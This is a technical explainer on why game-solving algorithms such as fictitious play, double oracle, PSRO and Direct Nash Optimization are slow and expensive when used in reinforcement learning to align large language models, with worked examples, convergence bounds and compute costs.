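# Why round-by-round game-solving algorithms are hard to run in large-scale reinforcement learning for language model alignment

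## Alignment as a game, and algorithms that solve games in rounds

Alignment training adjusts a large language model, already trained on large amounts of text, until its responses fit what people want from it. It usually uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses, a judge scores them, and an optimiser changes the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Most of this work tunes one model toward one fixed score. In some alignment problems, however, the value of one model's output depends on what another model does. If the judge only compares pairs of responses, a response is good or bad relative to its rival. If the aim is a model that resists manipulation, its safety depends on how skilled the manipulator is. Researchers treat such problems as games, and game theory offers several algorithms for solving them, the oldest from 1951.

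Those algorithms work in rounds. Each round computes an improved strategy against the players' current strategies, and the next round starts from that result. A round takes a few lines of arithmetic in a small game, but a full reinforcement learning run when the player is a large language model. This changes the resources the algorithms need and how useful their guarantees are.

### One step of reinforcement learning fine-tuning

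A language model reads a prompt x and gives each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) a probability. Multiplied along a whole response y, these give π(y|x), the probability that the model answers x with y. A rule of this kind is a *policy*. In their tutorial, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, write the goal of fine-tuning as

```
maximise over π:   average of r(x, y)  −  β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)
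```

Here r(x, y) is the judge's score. The judge may be a person, a reward model (a second network that predicts human ratings) or another language model. The second term is the *KL penalty*, which penalizes the policy for moving away from a *reference policy* π_ref, usually the model before reinforcement learning. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. According to *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024), the penalty gives some protection against reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the judge.

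The problem has an exact solution: π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). One multiplies each response's reference probability by an exponential of its score, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Nobody can carry this recipe out for a language model. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so there are more than 10^510 possible responses of 100 tokens, and the rescaling requires a sum over all of them. Training approaches the solution through samples instead. One step goes like this:

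1. The current policy writes several responses to each prompt in a batch. Each response is a *rollout*.
2. The judge scores the rollouts.
3. The optimiser nudges the weights so that better-scoring rollouts become more probable and worse ones less, while the KL penalty pulls the policy back toward the reference.

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), one of the methods in the tutorial, subtracts from each score the mean score for the same prompt and divides by the standard deviation. Four responses with scores 1, 0, 0 and 1 get the values +1, −1, −1 and +1, and the update makes the first and last more likely and the other two less likely. A clipping rule limits how far one step can move the policy. The older PPO (proximal policy optimisation) uses the same rule but also trains a critic, another network that estimates how well a half-written response will turn out, which takes up memory.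 All these methods update the same policy that generates the rollouts, so every update leaves the last batch slightly out of date.

### The preference game

Human feedback often consists of judgments that one response is better than another. Practitioners usually convert these comparisons into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that every response y has a score r(y) and that y beats y' with probability σ(r(y) − r(y')), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

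The conversion fails when preferences run in a circle. Zeng and colleagues construct a case with three people and three responses. The first person ranks them C, A, B, the second B, C, A, and the third A, B, C. Each person is consistent, but two out of three prefer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce those votes, because r(A) would have to exceed r(B), r(B) exceed r(C), and r(C) exceed r(A). The closest Bradley–Terry fit to evenly sampled comparisons gives all three responses the same score, so the scores reflect none of the majorities. Psychologists have long argued over whether any single person holds circular preferences, but the argument for the game doesn't depend on the answer, because pooling the votes of consistent people can produce a circle.

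Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, use the comparison directly, without a score. They define P(π ≻ π') as the probability that the judge prefers a response drawn from π to one drawn from π', averaged over prompts. In the *preference game*, one player chooses π and receives P(π ≻ π'), and the other chooses π' and receives 1 − P(π ≻ π'). One player's gain is the other's loss, so the game is effectively zero-sum.

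A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies from which no player gains by changing only its own policy. With the circular votes above, it is not an equilibrium for both players to always answer A, because either could switch to always answering C and win two-thirds of the time. A policy that gives each response a one-third probability wins exactly half its comparisons against any opponent, and the equilibrium is for both players to use it.

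Munos and colleagues use a variant of the example to compare maximising a Bradley–Terry reward with finding an equilibrium. Suppose each type of person cares about only one comparison: the first type prefers B to A, the second A to C and the third C to B. If the first type makes up 30 per cent of the population and the others 35 per cent each, a policy that maximises the Bradley–Terry reward always answers A. If the first type makes up slightly more than one third, with the others still equal, the policy always answers B. The equilibrium in the 30 per cent case gives A and B 35 per cent each and C 30 per cent, and it shifts gradually as the population does. Munos and colleagues regard this as a better match for a divided public. That is a value judgement, and one can doubt that a model should answer at random whenever its users disagree, but the abrupt switch from always A to always B is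 a real defect of the Bradley–Terry reward.

Their other argument applies more directly to training in rounds. When no set of scores fits the comparisons exactly, the best-fitting reward model depends on which policy generated the responses in its training data. A reward model fitted in one round is therefore somewhat wrong in the next, because the policy has changed. A preference model that takes both responses as input doesn't have this dependence if it has unlimited data and a perfect fit, but they acknowledge that some of it returns with finite data.

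Adding a KL penalty for each player gives the regularised game:

```
P_β(π ≻ π')  =  P(π ≻ π')  −  β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)  +  β · KL(π' ‖ π_ref)
```

Each player's payoff now includes a penalty for departing from the reference policy. Munos and colleagues prove that this penalty gives the game exactly one equilibrium, the *regularised equilibrium*. The equilibrium policy does at least as well as any opponent when the penalties count toward the payoff, but it wins at least half of the plain comparisons against every opponent only if the penalties are negligible. With a large β, it stays near π_ref whatever the judge prefers.

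A policy's *exploitability* is the most that any opponent could gain against it, and it measures how far the policy is from equilibrium. In the preference game without penalties, this is the opponent's best win rate minus one half. "Always A" has an exploitability of 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6, and the even mixture has zero. Zhang and colleagues use the *duality gap*, which is the sum of what both players could gain. Because the preference game is symmetric, the duality gap is twice the exploitability.

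Alignment also often involves a game whose players have different roles. An *attacker* model writes prompts meant to draw a harmful response from a *defender* model, and a judge decides whether the attempt worked. This game need not be zero-sum, because the defender may also earn reward for being helpful and the attacker for varying its prompts, so both can do better or worse at once. When the game isn't zero-sum, one has to work out separately for each player how much it could gain by changing only its own policy.

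### Solvers that compute best responses

A *best response* to a fixed opponent policy is the policy that scores highest against it. Fixing the opponent turns the game into ordinary reinforcement learning. In the preference game, the score of a response y is its win rate P(y ≻ π') against the fixed opponent π'. One can estimate this by sampling a response from π' and having the judge compare it with y. The solvers in this family differ mainly in which opponent they fix.

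*Fictitious play*, which Munos and colleagues trace to a 1951 paper by G. W. Brown, freezes an even mixture of every policy so far:

```
choose a starting policy π_1
for t = 1, 2, 3, ...
    opponent  ← even mixture of π_1, ..., π_t
    π_{t+1}   ← best response to opponent
return the even mixture of all policies
```

Playing a mixture means picking one of the old policies at random to answer each prompt. In zero-sum games the mixture approaches the equilibrium, but this doesn't establish how good the newest policy is on its own.

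McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced the *double oracle* algorithm in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (2003). An "oracle" is any procedure that returns a best response. In each round, the algorithm computes an equilibrium of the game restricted to the strategies found so far, then adds each player's best response to the other's equilibrium strategy.

```
give each player a set containing one starting policy
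repeat
    (μ_1, μ_2)  ← equilibrium of the small game in which
                  players may use only policies in their sets
    π_1         ← best response to μ_2, from all possible policies
    π_2         ← best response to μ_1, from all possible policies
    if neither best response gains more than ε: return (μ_1, μ_2)
    add π_1 and π_2 to the players' sets
```

Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, describe the double oracle algorithm as replacing one large game with a series of small games, which are easy to solve, and a series of single-player problems.

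In the circular votes example, the loop starts with both players at "always A". The best response is C, so the loop adds C to both sets. In the small game with A and C, the equilibrium is "always C", and the best response to that is B. With all three available, the equilibrium is the even mixture, which no policy beats, so the loop stops. Fictitious play from the same start also answers A with C, but its next opponent is half A and half C. The best response to that mixture is C again, with a win rate of 58 per cent, so the round produces no new policy.

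Double oracle was first applied to a robot crossing a building while an adversary placed sensors to spot it. On a map of 135 by 113 cells with 92 possible sensor placements, it took 30 rounds and 18.3 seconds, while solving the whole game as a single linear program took 8,713 seconds. The robot's oracle was a shortest-path algorithm. Calls to it took at least 90 per cent of the running time, yet a full round lasted well under a second. Each round also produced an upper and a lower bound on the value of the game, so the experimenters could stop at any point and know how far off they might be. Both bounds rely on exact best responses.

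A shortest-path algorithm cannot play a complex video game or write an essay. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, put deep reinforcement learning in the oracle's place and called the result *policy-space response oracles*, or PSRO:

```
give each player a set containing one starting policy
table  ← average payoff for each combination of policies
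σ      ← even weights over each player's set
repeat
    for each player i
        train a new policy by reinforcement learning,
            drawing its opponents from σ in every episode
        add the new policy to player i's set
    play the new combinations and fill in the table
    σ  ← meta-solver(table)
```

The *meta-solver* is whatever rule turns the table of payoffs into weights over old policies. Changing it recovers the older algorithms:

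| Opponents that the new policy trains against | Resulting algorithm |
|---|---|
| The most recent finished policy only | Iterated best response |
| All finished policies, with equal weight | Fictitious play |
| The equilibrium of the payoff table | Double oracle |
| The opponent's policy that is still in training | Independent reinforcement learning |

Lanctot and colleagues argue for a compromise between fictitious play, which doesn't account for how good the old policies are, and training only against an equilibrium, which may never expose a policy to situations that the equilibrium avoids. Their meta-solvers therefore keep some weight on every policy in the set.

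PSRO also applies in principle to games with any number of players and any payoffs, as Muller, Omidshafiei and colleagues note in *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning*. This would include games between an attacker and a defender. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024), a survey of the method, cites a game-theoretic framework for red teaming language models, that is, attacking them to find their faults. However, finding an equilibrium of the payoff table takes polynomial time only when the game is zero-sum with two players. For general payoffs the problem is PPAD-complete, which complexity theorists take as a sign that no fast general method exists.

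### Solvers that take limited steps

In the preference game without a penalty, a best-response policy may put all its probability on the one response that does best against the current opponent, which the next opponent will exploit. Zhang and colleagues avoid best responses because the next policy may be far from the current one, and because in some games the losses from always playing a best response to the last opponent grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

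*No-regret algorithms* change a player's policy gradually. A player's *regret* is how much more reward the best single policy, chosen in hindsight, would have received over all rounds against the same opponents. An algorithm is no-regret if its regret, averaged over rounds, shrinks toward zero. *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1996) gives a simple one for games small enough to write down as a table. The player keeps a weight on each option and chooses options with probability proportional to their weights. After each round, it learns what every option would have lost and multiplies each weight by b^loss, where b is a fixed number below one, so it chooses options that did badly less often. The guarantee holds against any opponent, even one who sees the player's probabilities before choosing. *Adaptive game playing using multiplicative weights* (Freund and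 Schapire, 1999) proves the result with the KL divergence, the same measure of distance that fine-tuning uses. If both players of a zero-sum game use a no-regret algorithm, their average policies approach an equilibrium.

Written for a language model, with scores in place of losses, the rule becomes *mirror descent*:

```
π_1 ← π_ref
for t = 1, 2, 3, ...
    generate responses with π_t
    have the judge compare them with other responses from π_t,
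        which gives a score r_t(y) for each response y
    π_{t+1}(y)  ∝  π_t(y) · exp( r_t(y) / η )
```

For the regularised preference game, r_t(y) is the win rate P(y ≻ π_t) minus β · log(π_t(y)/π_ref(y)). The new policy is the one that maximises

```
average of r_t(y)  −  η · KL(π ‖ π_t)
```

and this is the fine-tuning objective over again, with the current policy standing where the reference policy stood. The two coefficients do different work. β belongs to the game and determines where its equilibrium lies, whereas η belongs to the step and limits how far one round can travel. (Notation varies: Munos and colleagues use η for the learning rate, which is 1/η here.)

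Mirror descent stays closer to the current policy when η is larger. In the circular votes example with β = 0, suppose the current policy answers A half the time and B and C a quarter each. Against this policy, A wins 50 per cent of comparisons, B 46 and C 54, so a best response would answer C every time. Mirror descent with η = 0.1 moves the probabilities of A, B and C from 50, 25 and 25 per cent to 48, 16 and 36. With η = 1, it moves them only to 50, 24 and 26.

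The update contains the same impossible rescaling as before, so with a language model an *inner loop* of gradient steps has to approximate it. Zhang and colleagues do this without estimating each response's win rate. In every round, the current policy generates pairs of responses, the judge picks a winner from each pair, and training uses the results to fit the winner's lead over the loser in log-probability under the next policy. That lead should equal 1/(2η) plus a weighted average of the leads under π_ref (weight β/η) and π_t (weight 1 − β/η). No single pair will satisfy this condition exactly, but they prove that minimising the squared error over the full distribution of pairs gives precisely the mirror descent update.

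In Nash-MD, Munos and colleagues instead have the policy play against a blend of the current policy π_t and the reference policy π_ref, formed by multiplying powers of the two policies' probabilities. The blend needs only these two models, so there is no need to store older policies, as fictitious play requires.

### Two meanings of "sequential"

The literature calls both families *sequential* because round t+1 needs the output of round t. *Round-by-round scheme* is an unambiguous name for such an algorithm. Fictitious play cannot form its next mixture until the newest policy exists. Double oracle and PSRO need the new policies before they can enlarge the small game and compute the next opponents. In mirror descent, π_t generates the next round's rollouts, serves as the opponent, and is the point from which the η penalty measures distance. Extra hardware can shorten a round, and the two players'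 best responses within a round can be computed in parallel, because each is trained against a mixture that is already fixed. But a round cannot start until the previous one has finished, unless one changes the algorithm.

Game theorists also use "sequential" for games in which players move one after another. Poker is the standard example, and Lanctot and colleagues use the word in this sense when they call extensive-form games the multistep sequential case. Freund and Schapire describe "sequential play", in which one player announces a strategy and the other replies. Von Neumann's minmax theorem shows that this order does not affect the value of a zero-sum game if players may randomise. McMahan and colleagues distinguish their robot problem, in which both players commit to a policy at the start, from games made of many interdependent moves.

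Whether a game is sequential is independent of whether an algorithm solves it in rounds. The preference game is not sequential, because each player submits a response without seeing the other's, but every solver above works through it round by round. A game in which an attacker writes a prompt, reads the defender's reply and writes again is sequential, whether the two models learn in alternating rounds or in the same training loop.

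## How many rounds are needed and what each one costs

The running time of a round-by-round scheme is a simple product, because its rounds can't overlap:

```
total time  =  number of rounds × (generation + judging + training)
```

Estimates of the number of rounds come from game theory, and figures for the computing time each round takes come from engineering reports. The units rarely match, because theorists count exact updates and engineers count GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for one hour).

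### What happens inside a round

A language model writes one token at a time, each based on the ones before it, so ordinary decoding takes 10,000 steps to write a response of 10,000 tokens. With more processors, a model can write more responses at once, but each response still takes as many steps, so the longest ones hold up the batch. In one training run described in *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a report on a Cantonese reasoning model, responses averaged about 3,700 tokens, but a few ran to the limit of 16,384 and took up most of the clock time. Generation took 81 per cent of the time in a typical training step for the 8-billion-parameter version and 87 per cent for the 30-billion one.

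Judging is easier to spread over many machines. Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) note in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* that a reward model reads a finished response in a single pass and needs no gradients, so it can run on separate hardware. Checking a maths answer automatically takes almost no compute. However, a judge that writes out its reasoning has the same delay as the policy, because it is also a language model generating text one token at a time.

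Training can be only partly parallelized. Processors can share the work of one gradient step, but each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced.

Besta and colleagues distinguish the *work* of a computation, its total number of operations, from its *depth*, the longest chain of operations in which each depends on the one before. N processors can at best divide the work by N, and the depth limits how fast the computation can finish, however many processors are used. Adding rounds to a game-solving algorithm increases both its work and its depth.

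### Three rounds of Direct Nash Optimization

*Direct Nash Optimization* (DNO) is a practical approximation of mirror descent in the preference game. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) re-implemented it on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B and reported how long each stage took. They used a third of their 63,967 prompts in each of three rounds. In each round, the current model wrote five responses per prompt on four A100 processors, GPT-4o scored them, and training made high-scoring responses more likely relative to low-scoring ones.

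| Stage | Hours per round |
|---|---|
| Generation (about 107,000 responses) | 3–4 |
| Judging by GPT-4o, with parallel requests | about 2 |
| Training | 6–8 |
| Sum | 11–14 |

Without parallel requests, judging took five to six hours. The whole run took 35 to 45 hours, or roughly 13 hours a round, and made about 126,000 calls to GPT-4o. Half of those calls were for judging, and in the other half GPT-4o wrote one response to each prompt, which was then judged against the model's five.

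The number of judging calls is low because GPT-4o scored all six responses to a prompt in one call. These scores substitute for the win rates in the theory. Comparing the responses in pairs, as the definition of the preference game suggests, would take 15 calls per prompt and about 960,000 in total, or twice that if the judge saw every pair in both orders.

Training took longer than generation here, unlike in the Cantonese model, because the responses were fairly short and the model generated them in one large batch per round. The gradient steps also ran one after another, and the first round with Mistral took about 2,000 of them to train on about 64,000 pairs of responses in batches of 32.

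These runs date from 2024, and newer processors would shorten them. They also needed little compute for their time because they used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

### What the upper bounds allow

Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, compare how many updates various methods need to bring the duality gap of the preference game below ε. Mirror descent and two related self-play methods need on the order of 1/ε² updates, while EGPO and an "optimistic" form of mirror descent need on the order of 1/ε. These bounds leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

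The square comes from a compromise over step size. Let α = 1/η, so that a larger α means a larger step, and let D be the KL divergence of some opponent from the starting policy. For mirror descent with β = 0, the standard analysis shows that over T rounds this opponent's average win rate exceeds one half by at most

```
D/(αT)  +  α/8
```

Small steps make D/(αT) large because the policy takes many rounds to move away from where it started. Large steps make α/8 large because each one adapts the policy too much to an opponent that is about to change. The best α gives an error of √(D/2T), so halving the error takes four times as many rounds.

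EGPO reduces the loss from large steps by making a trial update against the current policy, returning to the current policy, and then making the real update using win rates against the trial policy. The number of rounds then grows only in proportion to 1/ε, but each round takes about twice as much computation because it contains two updates.

Suppose the target is a duality gap of 0.05, which means that no opponent wins more than 52.5 per cent of comparisons. Ignoring constants, a method that needs 1/ε² rounds takes 400 rounds, and one that needs 1/ε takes 20. At 13 hours a round, 400 rounds take about 217 days and 20 rounds take about 11 days, or 22 days if every round includes a trial update. For a gap of 0.025, the slower method needs 1,600 rounds, which take more than two years.

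Running 400 rounds would also take 8.5 million prompts at the rate Tsai and colleagues used them, and their dataset has only 64,000. Dividing the dataset among the rounds would leave 160 prompts for each. The rounds would be much shorter, but each update would use very little data.

An upper bound covers the worst possible game, so a particular game need not take 400 rounds. That figure also leaves out constants, which could raise or lower it. With them included, the formula above gives 800 × D rounds for a gap of 0.05. That is 8,000 rounds for an opponent at D = 10, whose responses are typically 22,000 times likelier than under the starting policy. If the starting policy gave all 10^510 responses of 100 tokens equal probability, D could be as high as 1,174. Starting from a trained model keeps D much lower, because sensible opponents are already fairly close to it.

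How much compute the rounds take depends on what counts as an update. Zhou and colleagues derive a form of EGPO in which each update is a single gradient step, and 400 gradient steps are only a fraction of one DNO round. Their derivation assumes that every possible response has its own adjustable parameter. In a neural network, a step that changes the probability of one response also changes many others, so one gradient step only roughly approximates the exact update. A long inner loop of gradient steps gets closer to the exact update, but it is also why a round takes 13 hours.

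### Games that double oracle solves very slowly

Zhang and Sandholm prove that double oracle can be slow by constructing games on which it is slow. In one of their games, chance picks one of k states, each player chooses 0 or 1, and the game ends. In state 1, player 1 wins if the two choices match. In every other state, player 1 wins unless it chose 0 and player 2 chose 1. A deterministic policy is then a string of k bits, one for each state. In a simple equilibrium, both players toss a coin in state 1 and choose 1 in every other state.

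Take k = 3, with player 1 starting from 111 and player 2 from 000. Player 1's best response to 000 is to copy it, which wins in every state. Player 2 can beat 111 only in state 1, by choosing 0 there. Its other two bits make no difference, so 000, 001, 010 and 011 are all best responses. Suppose an adversary settles such ties, and always picks the next string in counting order:

| Round | Player 1 adds | Player 2 adds |
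|---|---|---|
| 1 | 000 | 001 |
| 2 | 001 | 010 |
| 3 | 010 | 011 |

The small game between the strings found so far also has more than one equilibrium, and the adversary picks the one in which player 1 plays 111 and player 2 plays its newest string. Player 1 could do better by copying that string, but its set contains only the earlier ones. As a result, the algorithm counts in binary and takes at least 2^(k−1) rounds to bring either player's possible gain below 2/k. With 20 states, that is at least 524,288 rounds, or 778 years at 13 hours per round.

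The slowness in this example depends on Player 2 repeatedly adding strings that don't raise its payoff at all. Zhang and Sandholm point out that it disappears if the algorithm adds only policies that bring some minimum improvement.

Another of their games is slow to solve even without an adversary. Each player writes a k-bit number without seeing the other's. The larger number scores 1 point, or 2 if it is larger by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both players to write the highest number available. The best response is never more than one above the largest number in play, so the maximum rises by at most one per round. From a random start, double oracle takes a number of rounds proportional to 2^k on average.

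This is easy to turn into a preference game if the judge always prefers a number that is larger by one, and prefers a number that is larger by more than one with probability 3/4. Each response is then k tokens long, from a vocabulary of two. For k = 20, double oracle takes several hundred thousand rounds on average, while the mirror descent formula, starting from equal probabilities, reaches a gap of 0.05 within about 11,000 rounds. Limited steps can therefore need far fewer rounds than exact best responses in the worst case, although 11,000 rounds would still be impractical at 13 hours each.

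Typical games probably need fewer rounds. In both slow games, the algorithm has to work through a long sequence of policies one at a time. With a human or model judge, a clearer or more accurate response will probably beat most weaker ones, so a best response can skip many intermediate policies. Accepting an approximate equilibrium can also greatly reduce the number of rounds. In a game where one player tries to guess the other's k-bit string, Zhang and Sandholm show that double oracle needs exponentially many rounds to find an exact equilibrium but only about 2/ε rounds to get within ε, which is 40 rounds for ε = 0.05.

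They report that tens or hundreds of rounds have been enough in practice for strong play, even in games too large to enumerate, and cite work on the board game Stratego and the video game StarCraft. The robot problem of McMahan and colleagues took 30 rounds. But at 13 hours a round, 100 rounds would take 54 days.

### Fictitious play and Karlin's conjecture

The original 1951 proof that fictitious play converges guarantees only a very slow rate, which gets worse with each additional option the players have. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the duality gap after t rounds is always of order t^(−1/2), the same as for plain no-regret methods.

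The algorithm slows down because each new policy is a smaller part of the average than the last. In rock-paper-scissors, which has the same circular structure as the three-way vote, it repeats one best response for 1 round, the next for 3, then 5, 7 and so on. The first 400 rounds therefore contain only 20 such streaks. With language models, each round would be a training run, so 400 training runs would change the answer only 20 times.

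The constants can be favourable, though. In the three-way vote, the majorities are narrow, so a player never loses much by choosing badly, and fictitious play reaches a gap of 0.05 after about 20 rounds.

*A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (Daskalakis and Pan, 2014) disproved the conjecture when an adversary breaks every tie between best responses. In its counterexample, both players name a number from 1 to n, and one of them wins if the numbers match. The gap shrinks only as t^(−1/n). The way ties were broken seemed to cause the slow rate, because *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices* (Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono, 2019) proved Karlin's rate for the same game when ties are broken in a fixed order.

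In *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, Wang (2025) constructed a game with ten options per player and no ties after the first round, in which the gap shrinks as t^(−1/3). The game joins three copies of rock-paper-scissors so that play in one copy cancels progress in the others. In *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) constructed a game for every whole number k ≥ 2 with (k+1)² − 5 options, again without ties after the first round, in which the gap shrinks as t^(−1/k), so no single exponent covers all games. They also checked the proof in the proof language Lean.

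| Options per player | Gap after t rounds | Rounds to reach 0.05, ignoring constants | Time at 13 hours a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | t^(−1/2) | 400 | 217 days |
| 11 | t^(−1/3) | 8,000 | 12 years |
| 20 | t^(−1/4) | 160,000 | 237 years |
| 31 | t^(−1/5) | 3.2 million | 4,700 years |

These games are small, but they are carefully built to make convergence slow, and a real judge's preferences are unlikely to match them by chance. Researchers don't yet know which features of a game guarantee Karlin's rate, so there is no general way to test beforehand whether a preference game will converge at that rate.

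### The price of one best response in a large run

Reaching a best response requires running reinforcement learning until the score stops improving, which takes much more compute than one light DNO round. Published compute budgets differ by a factor of several hundred.

*Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports 240 to 288 GPU-hours per run on 7- or 8-billion-parameter models, or about three days on four H200 processors. The released run in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) took 763 GPU-hours for only 40 steps. The larger Cantonese model took 1,223 GPU-hours in its main reinforcement learning stage.

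*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) measured the training of Olmo 3, an open family of models. Preference optimisation and reinforcement learning for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning version took about 97,000 GPU-hours. Its rollouts averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and generating them took about eight times as long as the corresponding training step.

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used 100,000 GPU-hours for a single run of 7,400 steps with an 8-billion-parameter model. They also cite 100,000 GPU-hours for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model whose reinforcement learning used 3.75 per cent as much compute as its pre-training. They say reinforcement learning compute grew more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3 models.

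The table shows what 20 or 400 runs of each size would add up to. The processors differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

| One run | GPU-hours | 20 rounds | 400 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One DNO round, 7–8B (Tsai and colleagues) | 36–48 | under 1,000 | under 20,000 |
| *Context-Aware RL*, 7–8B | 240–288 | about 5,000 | about 100,000 |
| *CantoneseLLM v2*, 30B | 1,223 | about 24,000 | about 490,000 |
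| Olmo 3 reasoning model, 32B (Morrison and colleagues) | 97,000 | 1.9 million | 39 million |
| Longest run of Khatri and colleagues, 8B | 100,000 | 2 million | 40 million |

The entire Olmo 3 family took 8.3 million GPU-hours, including pre-training, failed runs and experiments. Four hundred best responses of the largest size, at 100,000 GPU-hours each, would take almost five times as much. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. At that price, one best response of this size costs $150,000 to $300,000, 20 cost $3 million to $6 million, and 400 cost $60 million to $120 million. A leading laboratory could pay for 20 with good reason, but 400 would be hard to justify for one stage of training.

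A round of the preference game probably needs less compute than the largest budgets suggest. Those budgets come from reasoning models with very long responses, while chat responses are shorter. There is also less to learn in a round that starts from the previous round's policy.

Stopping early also saves compute. Khatri and colleagues find that the gain from reinforcement learning follows an S-shaped curve. After C GPU-hours, a run has achieved a fraction 1/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B) of its eventual gain, where C_mid is the number of GPU-hours needed to reach half of it. In their recipe, B is about 2, so a run reaches 90 per cent of the gain at three times C_mid but needs ten times C_mid to reach 99 per cent. Training never quite reaches an exact best response, and most of the compute goes to the last few per cent of the gain.

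Published game-based alignment runs usually stop after a few rounds. Tsai and colleagues stopped after three, and they report that the largest run by DNO's inventors had six. The Llama model was still improving when training stopped. Its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o rose from 32 per cent before training to 39, 42 and 45 per cent over the three rounds. A few rounds can therefore be useful, but the convergence bounds don't explain these gains. For T = 3, the mirror descent bound on an opponent's advantage is √(D/6). When D is above 1.5, this bound is more than one half, which is already the largest advantage an opponent can have.

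## Best responses that are only approximated

The round counts above assume that every round delivers exactly the policy that the theory specifies. With a language model, no round does, because an inner loop of gradient steps only approximates the exact update. Algorithms that contain one optimisation problem inside each step of another are cases of *nested optimisation*:

```
theory:     π_{t+1}  =  exact solution of round t's inner problem
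practice:   π_{t+1}  =  policy after some gradient steps on a finite sample
```

The next round starts from the approximate policy, so its difference from the exact best response carries over. Zhou and colleagues warn that these errors accumulate and affect the algorithm's final result.

### What an unfinished round does

In mirror descent, the exact update adds r_t(y)/η to the log-probability of each response y before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. If training adds r_t(y)/η + e(y) instead, the resulting policy is the same as if the update had been exact but the judge's score for y had contained an error of η · e(y).

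Some errors are harmless by this measure. If training stops after making half of every change, the result is the exact update for twice the η. In the circular votes example with η = 0.1, the probabilities of A, B and C move from 50, 25 and 25 per cent to 49.5, 20 and 30.5, instead of the full update's 48, 16 and 36. The algorithm needs more steps because each one is smaller.

Uneven errors are worse. With η = 0.1, leaving one response 1.5 times too likely has the same effect as overrating its win rate by 4 percentage points, which is C's entire lead over A in the example. Random errors largely cancel over many rounds, but an error that recurs in the same direction, such as a drift toward longer responses, does not. Smaller steps also need proportionally smaller errors, because at η = 1 the same factor of 1.5 equals overrating the response by 40 points.

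### Direct Nash Optimization on paper

Direct Nash Optimization, the algorithm with the 13-hour rounds, shows how far practice can move from the exact update. Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, start from mirror descent with β = 0, so r_t(y) is simply the win rate of y against π_t. They turn the inner problem into a prediction task on pairs of responses:

```
target      =  σ( r_t(y1) − r_t(y2) )
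prediction  =  σ( η·log[π(y1)/π_t(y1)]  −  η·log[π(y2)/π_t(y2)] )
```

Training adjusts π to make the predictions match the targets. Because only differences between two responses appear, the sum over all responses, which is infeasible to compute, cancels out. If every prediction matches its target, π is the exact mirror descent update.

Rosset and colleagues prove that with N pairs, the squared distance between the learned policy and the exact update shrinks in proportion to 1/N. The proof assumes that the network can represent the exact update, and the bound is only useful if the sampled pairs cover the responses that matter. Rosset and colleagues expect the errors of individual rounds to add to the convergence bound, but don't prove it. Dividing a fixed dataset among 400 rounds instead of three leaves fewer pairs for each round, which makes the bound on the distance in each round about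 12 times as large.

The exact new policy always beats the old one, π_t. It maximises its win rate against π_t minus η · KL(π ‖ π_t). Since π_t itself would score one half on this objective, the new policy's win rate must be at least one half plus η times its KL divergence from π_t. In the example with η = 0.1, this guarantees a win rate of at least 50.4 per cent, and the actual rate is 50.9 per cent.

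Rosset and colleagues call this monotonic improvement, but it only compares each policy with the one before it. With the circular votes, three improvements can lead from "always A" to "always C" to "always B" and back to "always A".

### Direct Nash Optimization in practice

The version that Rosset and colleagues actually ran raised a 7-billion-parameter model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 7 to 33 per cent. Tsai and colleagues re-implemented it as follows:

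```
for each round t
    for each prompt
        sample five responses from π_t
        add one response written by a stronger "teacher" model
        have the judge score all six from 0 to 6
        keep pairs whose scores differ by a sufficient margin
    mix in some pairs from earlier rounds
    train on the pairs with a contrastive loss
```

**Sampled responses.** The exact r_t(y) is y's average win rate against everything π_t could write. An estimate from five comparisons can only be a multiple of 20 per cent, and its standard error for an evenly matched response is 22 percentage points. Training on many prompts averages out much of this noise, but it can't measure the quality of responses that are never sampled.

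In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that this can severely slow INPO, the mirror descent method of Zhang and colleagues, which also learns from its own samples. In the game they construct, the number of samples needed grows exponentially in 1/β. With β = 0.01, their bound implies a 90 per cent chance that 1.8 billion response pairs would bring no meaningful progress. With β = 0.1, the bound is too weak to rule anything out. The game is a worst case, but it suggests why a teacher's response could help, since it introduces text that the policy would rarely write.

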